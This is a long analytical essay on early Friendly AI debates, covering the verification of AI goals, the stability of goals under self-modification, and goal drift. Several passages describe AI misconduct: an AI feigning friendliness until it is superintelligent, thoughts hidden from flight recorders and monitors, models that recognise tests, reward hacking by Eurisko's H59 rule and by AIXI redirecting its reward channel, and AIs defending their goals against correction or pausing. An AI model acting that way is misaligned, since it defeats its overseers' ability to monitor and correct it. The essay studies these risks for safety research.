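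### The Riemann Hypothesis

In a scenario that Yudkowsky heard in many variants, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. To do so, the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everybody.

Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of finding a proof with ordinary computers and a 99% chance if it converts the solar system into computers. If the proof is its only supergoal and is worth 100, the two plans have expected values of 60 and 99. The AI converts the solar system, and it hasn't made a mistake, because nothing in its goals counts against the plan.

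If the proof is a subgoal, the AI seeks it because a person asked for it and because helping people is Friendly. The ordinary plan still scores 60. The other plan now earns nothing for the proof, because nobody will be left to receive it, and it loses an enormous amount for the deaths. Yudkowsky thought that making the proof a supergoal would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he noticed that people who wanted to control AIs kept proposing milder versions of it. They took something they wanted for a reason and tried to make it absolute, because absolute commands feel safer to humans.

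A subgoal can still go wrong if the AI fails to think far enough ahead. Yudkowsky wanted it to use quick checks to decide which plans need careful thought. People do this without noticing. They know to check the pavement before dropping a refrigerator from a third-floor window, but not before opening a bottle of Coke. An AI could begin by checking how many grams of matter a plan affects, which would flag a plan that uses up the solar system for careful thought.

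He also argued that an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to notice that this isn't Friendly, and that if AIs were prone to such errors, the programmers would see many harmless ones in the laboratory first. The first reassurance holds only if the AI has already learned roughly what Friendliness is. A brilliant AI with a bad description of it would foresee the deaths but weigh them wrongly. The second is hard to reconcile with his own advice to plan for a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, which might leave little time for harmless errors.

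### What SIAI asked of other projects

Yudkowsky didn't expect every AI company to build all this at once. He said the SIAI Guidelines included design features that might soon become necessary for "forward compatibility", so that builders could later make their existing systems safe without starting again.

In his *SIAI critique*, Hibbard quoted part of the fifth recommendation, which called for causal validity semantics and required an AI to model the process that had led to its own creation. Hibbard objected that any adequate theory of intelligence would already include modelling the world, so the requirement did not belong in a theory of friendliness. He was right that an intelligent AI would probably find out how it was made. But it could know its whole history without seeing any reason there to change its goals, and Yudkowsky wanted to design an AI that would see such reasons.

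CFAI gives more practical advice. A commercial project that seriously thought its AI might one day surpass humans should install each structural feature one step before the AI needed it:

- External reference semantics should be in place before the AI can resist changes to its supergoals, or realise that resisting would serve them.
- Shaper/anchor semantics are due when the AI starts making decisions that depend on where the programmers' knowledge of Friendliness comes from.
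- Causal validity semantics should be in place before the AI can discover something that discredits most of what its programmers taught it.

Yudkowsky thought a company could settle for the tenth of the work on Friendliness content that gives 90% of the benefit. He accepted that a business wouldn't want its data-mining software arguing with the chief executive about layoffs. But he wanted even commercial systems to derive all their goals from one source, because programmers can easily turn such goals into separate drives later, but the reverse is much harder. SIAI, which intended to build a superintelligence, would put in as much Friendliness as the AI could represent at each stage.

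SIAI also hoped to employ a "Friendship Evangelist" to help other projects. This person would know SIAI's research but stay off its programming team, so they could sign other companies' secrecy agreements. In 2001 SIAI's only expert was Yudkowsky, who couldn't sign them because he expected to lead SIAI's own project.

### What nobody could have programmed

Parts of the design were ready to code. The formula for desirability and the rule for updating beliefs are standard mathematics, and a competent programmer could have built the AI with the monitor quickly. Yudkowsky thought external reference semantics could be added to any existing AI that stored its goals as explicit statements.

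He could not supply the meaning of the statements. His diagrams show boxes with labels such as "Fulfill user requests", joined by arrows with percentages. He warned repeatedly that a box stood for a mass of memories and experience rather than a piece of data, so the diagram was to the AI's thoughts what a flowchart is to a programmer's mind. An AI would need working concepts of a request, a programmer and a person before any arrow could function. He left those concepts to his separate theory of general intelligence, which nobody had turned into a working system either. He had also "pulled out of a hat" the percentages in his first example of an affirmation, and he gave no method for finding the right ones.

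The most important terms in the later stages came with no procedure for applying them. The AI was to keep valid shapers, discard invalid ones and imitate a "normative" human (roughly, an idealised one). Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, complained that the Guidelines had relied on "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them.

Yudkowsky came closest to a definition when he suggested superimposing the preferences of all people. Selfish wishes would mostly cancel out because each person favours someone different, while altruistic ones would reinforce each other like the light in a laser. If one child wants all of a chocolate bar and another wants to split it evenly, the fair answer is half each, not a compromise between their demands. The proposal gives a rough idea of the target but no way to measure it. Its flaw is that it would also reinforce a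 prejudice that nearly everyone shares.

Learning from people's reasons requires a good grasp of moral philosophy, and Yudkowsky expected a young AI's attempts at it to be useless or right only by coincidence. He conceded that shapers might still be useless when a hard takeoff first became possible, so the AI might need its most important safeguard before it was intelligent enough to use it.

He didn't see the lack of a formal specification as simply a failure, because he held that anything people could fully formalise or prove correct was too simple to contribute much to intelligence. If so, most of an AI's intelligence would have to come from parts that people couldn't fully formalise, and anyone who wanted proof that the AI was Friendly would have to look for it in those parts.

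## What it meant to inspect or verify an AI's goals

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that anything people could prove correct was too simple to matter much to intelligence. By 2006 he was citing mathematical proofs of correctness for computer chips as a model for AI. The change is hard to follow in the original messages because people used "verify", "inspect" and "guarantee" for several different things.

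Suppose some builders believe that their AI wants to help people. They could check this in any of four ways:

| Standard | What the builders do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Watch what the AI does in many test cases | It may be helping only because someone is watching |
| Internal reasons | Read the goals and beliefs behind each action | The AI may have hidden some of them |
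| Development | Predict what it will want after it has grown or rewritten itself | A small error now may become a large one later |
| Proof | Derive mathematically that the program has a stated property | The stated property may be the wrong one |

An AI's goals can pass one check and fail another. For example, a programmer can prove things about a program without running it, and a person can understand a friend's reasons perfectly without knowing what that friend will want in thirty years.

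### The flight recorder

CFAI considers an AI that has suffered a catastrophic failure of Friendliness and is clever enough to know that its programmers would stop it. Such an AI would pretend to be Friendly until it was superintelligent. Its programmers could not detect the failure by watching its behaviour, or by reading its thoughts if they started after it had disguised them. Yudkowsky proposed fitting the AI with a "flight recorder" to deal with this.

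The recorder depends on deterministic hardware, in which the same state and the same inputs always produce the same next state. It logs every external input to the AI, including keystrokes and changes to the source code, and records when each arrived to the nearest tick of the processor's clock. The builders can then rerun the original program with the same inputs at the same moments, and stop it at any instant to see the exact state of the AI's mind.

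A full replay would confirm that nothing had reached the AI except what is in the log. Yudkowsky cared more about the extra time for detection. A deceptive AI has to form the intention to hide its thoughts, and at that instant it hasn't hidden them yet. With a recorder, nobody has to notice right then, because people can search for that instant years later with better tools, so the AI would have to hide its plan from every tool anybody might ever invent.

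This advantage shrinks if AI advances quickly. If an AI goes from human level to superintelligence in three weeks, as Yudkowsky wanted designers to assume, tools developed over the next decade will come too late to help.

The recorder had to run on every version of the AI from the first that could read its own source code or form its own concepts, and on any earlier AI that had passed material on to it. The log had to be on media that nobody, including the staff, could overwrite. People had to write the analysis tools without the AI's help, a requirement Yudkowsky expected programmers to find extremely onerous.

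Replaying an AI's whole life takes as much computation as the AI has used so far, so on the original hardware a three-year-old AI would take three years to replay. If the builders store a snapshot every week, they can reconstruct any moment with at most a week's worth of computation. But Yudkowsky still thought only very large and rich projects would have a flight recorder, and he didn't expect SIAI to start out with one. He also thought it would reduce anxiety far more than it reduced risk.

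For everyone else he suggested a "poor man's flight recorder". The AI would accept that it might go wrong, and would help its programmers build a subsystem that wrote readable summaries of its thoughts to a record the AI couldn't alter. This works only if the wish to hide something shows up in the summaries, a person can recognise it there, and the subsystem records it before the AI can interfere. Many language models of 2026 write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a somewhat similar record, subject to the same conditions.

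### Counting near misses

In the tournament run by Friendly AIs, the AIs had to abandon the whole procedure if the full check ever caught a defect that the light check had missed. Such a miss would have been evidence that the light check had other gaps, and the AIs would have ignored that evidence if they had patched only the one gap and carried on.

Suppose, as an illustration added here, that 10,000 newcomers go through both checks and the full check never catches a defect that the light one missed. If such near misses happened more than 3 times in 10,000, there would be at least a 95% chance of having seen one by now, so the true rate is probably lower. Yudkowsky guessed that there are a thousand near misses for every defect that gets past both checks. If so, fewer than 3 newcomers in 10 million would probably carry an undetected defect.

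But nobody can measure the thousand directly, because nobody knows about the defects that get past both checks. Builders could plant defects and count how many get through, but they could only plant the kinds they had thought of.

### Leitl asks for a prediction

Inspection deals with the AI as it is now, but Leitl (2000) asked about what it would become. In *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, a message of 18 September, he asked how Yudkowsky could predict the growth of an AI's core while its complexity exploded, and guarantee that it would obey a given set of constraints at every step. He wanted a proof rather than "nebulous goals".

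Leitl also asked how one piece of code could formally predict what another would do in all circumstances, despite Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He summed up the two demands by saying that the builders can't tell what the AI will do if they make it, and the AI can't tell what it will do if it makes itself.

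Yudkowsky answered the same day, "I do not propose to predict the growth of the core," and said he wasn't proposing to make formal predictions of any kind. He thought that if he built an AI well inside the range of friendly minds, arguments about the edges of that range wouldn't matter. He couldn't predict how the molecules in a skyscraper would behave, or define exactly what counts as a skyscraper, but he could tell one from a hut. He allowed three possibilities: the AI would be friendly, it would be unfriendly, or he had failed to understand what was going on. All else being equal, he expected it to be friendly.

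The skyscraper is a poor comparison, because skyscrapers don't redesign themselves. Matt Gingell (2000), another member of the list, described the disagreement better that evening. He imagined a map on which each point is a possible mind, paired with the successor it would design. Yudkowsky seemed to picture something like a whirlpool, where any mind that starts near the friendly centre keeps designing successors that are also near it. Leitl seemed to picture friendly and unfriendly regions so tangled together that the outcome might depend on how the first version rounded its numbers. Gingell found the tangled map more plausible but attributed this partly to pessimism.

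Nobody on the list could determine which map was right. If the tangled map was right, the builders could correctly read every thought in the current AI and still know nothing about its descendants.

Yudkowsky gave a better answer to part of this six years later, in his chapter on global risk (Yudkowsky, 2006). He described a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns his friend will make, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. Similarly, someone who knows what an AI is aiming at doesn't need to forecast its growth step by step. But the passenger is assuming that his friend won't change his mind on the way, and Leitl had asked Yudkowsky to prove that an AI wouldn't change its goals.

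### What undecidability rules out

Leitl's appeal to Gödel is one of several objections based on the limits of computation. The one that applies most directly to checking an AI rests on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a certain property and others lack it, and the property concerns what a program computes, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property.

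No checker can determine, for every program, whether it multiplies correctly. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P until it finishes, discards the result, and then multiplies the two numbers it was given. The new program multiplies correctly only if P finishes, so we could use the checker to find out whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. The same argument applies to friendliness, if friendliness is a property of the program's output.

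But builders only need to check their own program, not every program the theorem covers. For example, a program can multiply *a* by *b* by starting a total at zero and adding *a* to it *b* times. After *k* additions, the total is *k* × *a*. This is true at the start, when *k* and the total are both zero, and each addition keeps it true. The program stops after *b* additions, when the total is *b* × *a*. This proves the answer right for every pair of whole numbers, which no amount of testing could do. The proof works because the programmer chose a program that was easy to prove things about.

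In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky replied that engineers can build chips that multiply reliably, despite Rice's theorem, because they stick to designs they understand. Civil engineers can't say whether an arbitrary structure would hold a 30-ton lorry, but they don't need to, because they can design a particular bridge with a safety margin and show that it will hold at least that much.

Requiring proof means that builders have to give up any design they can't prove things about, which might include all the most capable ones. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave some grounds for this worry in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He showed that the mathematical analysis of prediction algorithms runs into Gödel's incompleteness once the algorithms are more than moderately complex. Very powerful predictors exist, but mathematical analysis can't be used to discover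 them.

Legg had also sketched a proof that provably Friendly AI was impossible, but according to Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, the proof turned out not to be sound. A reader of that essay pointed out a way around this kind of argument. Legg's theorem makes it hard to prove that an AI is powerful, but the builders could assume it is powerful and try to prove only that, if so, it is also safe. Nobody has shown whether such a proof is possible for a capable AI.

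### From common sense to theorems

Yudkowsky (2008) dated his change of mind to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled realising that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have killed everybody, in so far as the plan was coherent at all. He had constructed careful arguments for going ahead without full knowledge, but he came to see that a good argument for taking a risk does not reduce the risk. The only rule that would have saved him was to refuse to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe". The claim "All else being equal, it should be friendly" doesn't meet that standard.

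Legg objected in the comments that this was a risky strategy too. He thought anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and that somebody else would probably build the first powerful AI before they finished. Another commenter replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know it's a good place to be.

In January 2005 Yudkowsky said what he wanted to prove. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, defined Friendliness in the technical sense as an invariant that people can prove a self-improving AI obeys. He wasn't asking for absolute certainty. The assurance would hold only if the chips worked as their designers said, and he wanted to allow for errors there, so that a single flipped bit couldn't destroy the system. He divided the work into four problems:

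1. Find a class of invariants that a self-improving AI can provably keep.
2. Given one of these invariants, design an AI that proves it will keep it.
3. Find a reliable way to translate a human intention into an invariant.
4. Intend something good.

A solution to the first two could be worthless without the third, as he showed with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. Builders might prove that a practical version of AIXI would always maximise its "reward channel", by which they mean a big green button that they press when they are pleased. The AI could then change what the reward channel refers to, from the button to a counter inside the machine, and run the counter up for ever without violating the theorem.

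He therefore wanted the AI to check its code against the invariant and the invariant against its programmers' intentions. He was still working out how to do the second check, and hoped for something like 90% confidence in it. This was a large concession, because proving the code correct to sixty decimal places would not reduce the remaining chance, roughly one in ten, that the invariant doesn't match what people meant.

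The 2006 chapter added the comparison with chips. A manufacturer can't patch a chip after making it, so engineers try hard to get it right beforehand. Harvard Edge's *Week 13* (2024), a set of course notes on chip design, gives the usual example of a fault in how Intel's Pentium divided numbers, which cost the company $475 million in 1994. Yudkowsky thought the builders of a powerful AI would also have no second chance.

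Yudkowsky described how engineers proved that a chip with 155 million transistors was correct. A person chose each intermediate result to aim for, a theorem-proving program worked out the formal steps to reach it, and a much simpler program checked every step. People make too many mistakes to check a proof of ten billion steps themselves, but a machine can check ten billion steps as reliably as ten. The person was still needed because the theorem-provers of the time had too many possible steps to search without guidance. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with a person's inventiveness and a machine's reliability might check changes to itself in this way.

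The comparison works well for the method and the stakes, but less well for the thing to be proved, because engineers already have an exact definition of multiplication.

By this time Yudkowsky had moved on from CFAI. He later warned visitors to his website that anything from 2001 or earlier was effectively written by a different person with the same name. When a newcomer to LessWrong asked how CFAI differed from SIAI's current thinking, the answer in *cfai doc in siai faq* was that it was simplest to call CFAI obsolete, since *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* had largely replaced it. This settles what Yudkowsky believed, but his change of mind doesn't affect how well a flight recorder would work.

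### Tests or theorems

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of an October 2013 argument about these questions. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI debated the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Everyone agreed that an AI would be much more complicated than a Mars rover. Steinhardt thought this was a reason to rely less on formal proof and more on statistical guarantees, while Yudkowsky thought it was a reason to try harder for proof.

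Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only under the conditions it assumes. If the first thousand draws from a well-mixed barrel are all good, the next one probably will be too. But a thousand good tests on a weak AI don't give the same assurance about that AI after it becomes superintelligent, because that is like drawing from a different barrel.

Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. At first it can only do this by making them happy, so it passes 10,000 tests in a row. Then it becomes able to produce smiles directly, and it stops making people happy. Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI strangely brittle for something so capable. Yudkowsky answered that the AI had always understood the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI because they had seen only its behavior and didn't know its goal.

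He thought this sort of mistake was more likely with goals than with beliefs. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which the rest of the system may detect. If a tenth of its goals are wrong, no prediction fails, so the system has no evidence of the error. The more opaque the AI is, the less likely the programmers are to notice the error themselves.

Yudkowsky was willing to include a learned vision system in a Friendly AI, even if nobody could interpret its learned numbers, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and the system supplied beliefs rather than decisions. Large language models don't have this division, because the same opaque weights produce both what the model believes and what it does.

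He wanted to prove things about the AI's reasoning, for instance that it would keep revising its beliefs in roughly the right way. He didn't want to prove theorems about the outside world, because he thought logic suited it poorly, though it suits transistors well.

### "Provably Friendly" and its critics

Goertzel had rejected the demand for proof well before this. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), he complained that he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for it, so he had to construct one himself. He didn't believe the resulting argument, which was that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly architecture would probably have a hard takeoff, and that disaster would probably follow.

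Goertzel and Pitt later gave three specific reasons to doubt that anyone could prove an AI Friendly:

- The proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics.
- It would need a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have struggled for a very long time to formalise human morality.
- If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, somebody would have to formalise those too, and physicists don't yet have a complete and consistent theory of the physical world.

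They said they would love to be wrong.

Yudkowsky's point that the proof would be about the AI's reasoning, not the world, partly answers the objection from physics. But such a proof guarantees less, because an AI that provably tries to help people can still harm them if it is mistaken about the facts. The objection about definition is stronger, and Yudkowsky could hardly dispute it, since it is the third problem on his own 2005 list.

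Other critics doubted that a finished proof would guarantee safety. In a comment quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, Wei Dai feared that someone would prove a design safe, only for the proof or its formal notion of safety to turn out to be wrong. He had seen this happen a lot in cryptography, even after decades of research on how to do such proofs. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* argued that Yudkowsky ought to be uncertain about a proof of Friendliness, since he held that a reasoner should be uncertain even about mathematics.

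A mistake in the proof is now a smaller danger than a wrong definition of "safe". A small checking program can rule out nearly all mistakes in the steps of a proof, but it can't check whether the theorem's definition of "safe" matches what people mean by the word.

### Formal verification in 2026

The objection from labour has become much weaker. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Yudkowsky described this division of labour in 2006, but here an AI did much of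 the work of choosing the next step. The missing mathematics that worried Goertzel and Pitt is also less of an obstacle when AI can supply new mathematics.

The Riemann Hypothesis has been a precise statement since 1859, so mathematicians know what a proof would have to show. Nobody has a comparably precise statement of what it would mean to prove an AI Friendly.

Proving ordinary software correct lies somewhere between the two. The programmer writes a specification, and a tool turns the program and the specification into a list of mathematical statements that a person or another program must then prove. In slides for a talk in June, Lean (2026), the project behind the language, acknowledged that this approach "has not scaled so far" when combined with proof assistants like its own. Galois, a company that specialises in formal verification, is more optimistic. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way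 Out of This* argues that AI can now automate constructing the proofs, the hardest and slowest part of the work, which leaves the specification to people.

The most ambitious recent proposal would build safety proofs into the world's infrastructure. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro imagine a group that uses AI to design a deadly virus, has a laboratory make it, and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, the attack would have to get past several barriers. The design software would produce only what it could prove safe for humans. Data-centre chips would run AI programs only if they had a safety certificate, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would need their own proofs before operating.

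The proposal avoids having to define Friendliness as a whole, because each machine needs only its own narrower rule. Some of these rules look feasible, such as requiring a chip to check a certificate, which is a purely mathematical task. "Safe for humans" is much harder, because proving that a molecule is harmless requires a formal model of the human body, and the proof is only as good as the model. This is Goertzel and Pitt's objection about the environment, applied to biology. Critics of such schemes expect that engineers will still have to rely mainly on testing, and doubt that AI will be able to help with the necessary proofs before it is superintelligent.

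Testing has a new difficulty, however, because a model may suspect that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would, so this doesn't prove deceit. But its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of what it will do when it thinks nobody is checking, and running more tests that it also recognises won't help. The builders have to make the tests indistinguishable from real use, or find out why the model behaves as it does.

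## Whether goals would survive self-modification

An AI that passes every inspection can still rewrite itself afterward. By 1983, Douglas Lenat had seen self-modification go wrong in Eurisko, his program whose rules could create and edit other rules.

### The rule that took the credit

Eurisko kept a score of how valuable each rule was. One of the first rules it wrote, H59, quickly rose almost to the top of the scale. Lenat was excited but couldn't see why it scored so well. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. This kind of cheating was hard to prevent, because the rules could edit all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat put there. He finally sealed off a small part of the code so the rest of the system couldn't change it.

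Other changes went wrong without any cheating. One new rule called for deleting every rule Eurisko had written, on the grounds that they were all terrible. Eurisko happened to delete that rule among the first, which ended the problem. Eurisko also rewrote parts of its own program, replacing general operations with faster, narrower ones. A few of these changes were improvements, but most were bugs.

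CFAI accepted that Lenat's remedy had worked for Eurisko and would probably work in the early stages of any AI. Yudkowsky didn't expect it to keep working. Suppose programmers add code that makes an AI believe the sky is green, whatever its camera shows. A young AI will believe it, but an AI that can examine its own beliefs and trace their origins will notice that this one ignores all the evidence, and will treat it as a fault. Yudkowsky expected the same to happen to a goal if the AI could see no reason for it. Locking the goal wouldn't help much, since an AI that can rewrite everything else can route its decisions around the locked part.

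He also wanted a mature AI to be able to repair its goal system, which a permanent seal would prevent. So CFAI kept Lenat's ban but changed the reason for it. The programmers would tell a young AI that editing its own goal system is very likely to do harm, and the AI would refrain for that reason. As it became better at predicting what a particular edit would do, it could make the safe ones.

This works only if the AI knows how far ahead it can predict. Yudkowsky argued that an AI wouldn't share the human tendency to overrate itself, and that it would lose little by waiting longer to be sure. The first claim is hard to square with H59, a heuristic in Douglas Lenat's Eurisko program that earned a high rating by listing itself as a discoverer of other valuable findings.

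### Why a Friendly AI would refuse

CFAI argues that a Friendly AI would not give itself an unFriendly goal. The AI expects its future actions to follow from its goal system, so it predicts that adding such a goal would probably lead to unFriendly actions. It judges that prospect by its current goals and finds it undesirable.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gives the best-known form of the argument. Gandhi doesn't want to kill people. If someone offers him a pill that he knows will make him want to, he will probably refuse it even if nobody forbids him to take it, because he can foresee that he would kill people afterwards and he objects to that now.

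The same reasoning would protect almost any goal, so an AI that starts out with a bad goal will defend it just as firmly as a good one. CFAI makes fun of a man who says he must keep caring about hamburgers, because if he stopped he would have fewer hamburgers in his collection. Yudkowsky called this circular, and it is circular as a justification for collecting hamburgers, but it predicts the man's behavior quite well. He will refuse a pill that would stop him caring about hamburgers, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses his pill.

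Yudkowsky didn't want an AI's goals to be fixed. CFAI lists "preserving the current supergoal content" as something to avoid. In a message of February 2002, he feared that without extra structure an AI's goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", even where people could see that they were wrong. External reference semantics was meant to prevent this by making the AI treat its description of Friendliness as a guess. The 2010 paper made the same point with the example of an AI given the explicit moral values of 1800, which might now be fighting to bring back slavery. But Yudkowsky and colleagues thought most random changes to an AI's values would be worse than no change, so they wanted it to accept corrections but reject accidental changes.

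The 2010 paper claims that an AI's goals would be stable only in the case where it can correctly predict the results of changing itself. Gandhi has been told what the pill does, but a self-improving AI may not know what a change to itself will do. A pill that sharpened Gandhi's memory and also made him slightly less bothered by other people's pain would be much more dangerous than the original pill, because he might take it.

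CFAI considers the possibility that an AI would make disastrous changes because it thought they were desirable, but dismisses the question as missing the point. Yudkowsky wrote that the task was to get the AI to see undesirable changes as undesirable. This is a fair description of the task, but it gives no reason to think that an AI that judges changes correctly at the start will keep doing so.

### What would grow back

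CFAI's second argument is that an AI will restore a good feature it has lost. Suppose a programmer gives a seed AI a faster sorting algorithm. If someone swaps in a slower one, the AI will switch back as soon as it notices. If someone also deletes all memory of the faster one, the AI will eventually find the fastest method it can, and may arrive at the same algorithm. It doesn't matter who invented the feature first, because the AI would have invented it once it was clever enough.

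Yudkowsky turned this into a rule that any subgoal the AI couldn't produce for itself is unstable. Under this rule, programmers can add a subgoal that a young AI couldn't yet have thought of, but they can expect it to last only if a more mature version would have thought of it.

Yudkowsky applied the rule to the injunction that an AI should never hide its thoughts from its programmers. To reinvent the injunction, the AI has to understand that the programmers form a picture of its goals from what they observe, compare that picture with what they know about Friendliness, and correct any difference. It also has to accept that a future version of itself might go wrong and want to hide the fact. Yudkowsky thought an AI that understood all this would rebuild the safeguard even if somebody deleted every concept connected with it.

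This is harder than the sorting example suggests. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to restore a faster algorithm, but it has a reason to restore its openness with its programmers only if it still wants what they would correct it towards. CFAI says that for Friendliness to be completely stable, it would have to return even after someone had deleted all of it, which would take an argument that could persuade a mind with no preferences at all. Yudkowsky described this as a meaning of life that one could explain to a rock. He didn't have one, and he conceded that in this ultimate sense Friendliness was unstable. He hoped that an AI stripped of every goal would shut itself down in an orderly way.

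A list member who posted as Zero Powers argued that the plan would fail because nobody can impose friendliness on a superior. His example, which Wei Dai would later use too, was people who have sex without having children. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had in effect given people drives without the reasons for them, whereas his AI would know the reason for each of its subgoals.

But people have known since Darwin why they have the desires they do, and very few have responded by trying to spread their genes as widely as possible. Explaining where a desire came from persuades only someone who already cares about the purpose behind it. Yudkowsky's reply therefore works for subgoals but not for the supergoal.

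### The drift objection

Matt Gingell raised the worry about drift in September 2000, during the argument with Leitl about predicting an AI's growth. He compared the SIAI plan to hoping that a friendly strain of bacteria would eventually evolve into friendly people. Yudkowsky agreed that changes would build up if only inertia held an AI's motives in place. He thought they wouldn't if the AI was trying to stay within a region of friendly minds that its builders had pointed out to it, and he asked what force could push such an AI out of that region.

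Goertzel (2002), in *Novamente goal system*, described a way for it to happen without any such force. The message was a draft section of a book about Novamente. It imagines an AI that sincerely modifies itself in order to stay Friendly:

1. The AI makes a small mistake in one of its changes, and becomes slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. Goertzel thought a mistake like this was almost inevitable at some point.
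2. It uses this slightly worse judgement to evaluate the next change.
3. It may now approve something that it would earlier have rejected, and its judgement may get worse again.

At every step the AI prefers to be Friendly and would refuse Gandhi's pill if it recognised it. Goertzel added that no step has to be a mistake, because the AI's notion of Friendliness might shift gradually through a series of successful changes.

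Goertzel doubted that an AI could keep its concept of Friendliness from changing substantially, even if it were given a second goal of doing so, because every concept in a mind gets its meaning from its relations to all the others. In Novamente, the item that stood for Friendliness was connected to a huge number of other items. If those changed, its meaning would change too, even if the item itself stayed the same.

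Suppose an AI's goal is to avoid harming people, and the AI redesigns the part of itself that decides what counts as a person. If the new concept leaves out people in comas, the AI will treat them differently, even though it hasn't edited the goal itself. Lenat's remedy has the same problem, since the words in a sealed-off sentence can still change meaning.

Goertzel thought Yudkowsky was relying on an intuition that an AI capable of sophisticated self-modification would make too few errors for its goals to degenerate. Goertzel's own intuition was less clear, and he didn't claim that its goals would certainly drift.

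### A million changes

The 2010 paper supposes that an AI may have to make a million changes to its code, one after another, without a single catastrophe. If each change has a probability *p* of causing a lasting error, and the errors are independent, then

chance of no lasting error after *n* changes = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at one in a million and *n* at a million, this comes to about 37%. For a 99% chance, *p* would have to be about one in 100 million.

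The result depends heavily on whether the AI can repair its errors and on whether the errors have a common cause. The table uses made-up figures to illustrate how much these two factors matter.

| Assumption | Chance that the goal survives a million changes |
|---|---|
| One error per million changes, no repair | 37% |
| The same, but the AI repairs 99.9% of its errors before they affect anything else | 99.9% |
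| The same repair rate, but with a 1% chance that the AI has a blind spot that lets a fatal error through | 98.9% |

People sometimes multiply small risks together to show that drift is inevitable, but this proves very little because repair makes an enormous difference. The blind spot is the harder problem, though it looks minor by comparison. The AI can reduce ordinary errors as far as it likes by checking more often, but checking with the same faulty judgement cannot bring the last figure above 99%.

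Goals can also be more likely to survive if the risk of error in every change comes from the same possible flaw. If one method is used to check a million changes, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the method is useless, the AI has a 99.9999% chance of getting through them all safely. But nobody has grounds for being that confident in a method of judging what is Friendly.

Whether repair works depends on what the AI compares itself with. Suppose a carpenter cuts 10,000 planks, measuring each against the one before, and each cut is a millimetre too long or too short at random. The last plank will typically differ in length from the first by about 100 millimetres. If his saw always cuts a millimetre too long, the last plank will be ten metres longer than the first. If he measures every plank against the first one instead, none will differ from it by more than a millimetre.

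Goertzel was describing drift in which each version of an AI copies its goals from the previous version, so errors accumulate. Yudkowsky designed external reference semantics so that the AI would instead check its goals against what its programmers originally meant. This is a good answer to simple drift but a weaker one to Goertzel's point about meaning, because the AI has to use concepts such as "programmer" and "what they meant" to make that check, and those concepts can change too.

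### Ways of catching the errors

CFAI proposes an "improvements counter" for any system that can improve itself. Yudkowsky's example was a program like Eurisko that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day. If it made 50,000 that no programmer had approved, it would stop improving itself and call for help. At 51,000 it would shut down.

At one error per million, a batch of 50,000 changes would be free of errors about 95% of the time, and people could check every batch. Yudkowsky admitted that the counter wouldn't catch a takeoff made up of a few very good improvements. He also saw that an AI might one day notice that something had switched it off for eight hours and treat this as a fault to fix. A mature AI would therefore have to want the pause. The programmers would explain to it that self-improvement leads to Friendliness only while human guidance keeps up.

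Goertzel's tentative remedy for drift was similar to this. He suspected that an AI might keep a human notion of Friendliness only by continually dealing with friendly humans, as members of a culture keep their concepts in line with one another's, though he admitted that this was not a complete solution. Both approaches rely on people at first, and only for as long as people can follow what the AI is doing.

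The other proposal, the "wisdom tournament", was meant to address blind spots. An AI would work out how it would have behaved if it had lacked some of its knowledge or had an error planted in its reasoning, and whether it would have recovered. If not, it would look for a general improvement that it could plausibly have had at the time, without relying on knowing the answer. Yudkowsky thought that actually running the damaged version would be "vastly unsafe", because the most instructive cases would be AIs on the verge of turning unFriendly. He suggested that the AI imagine the damaged version's thoughts alongside its own and watch for any plan to escape, but he wasn't sure how to make even this safe.

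### Goals and weather

Goertzel and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on SL4 in May 2002. Goertzel wrote that it was very hard to predict from first principles whether a complex system would be stable. He gave the weather as an example. People had made plausible arguments about the stability of weather systems until the 1970s, when Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became widely known, and even then nobody could predict a particular weather system in detail. Goertzel expected the real study of how goal systems behave to begin only when there were AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees to experiment on.

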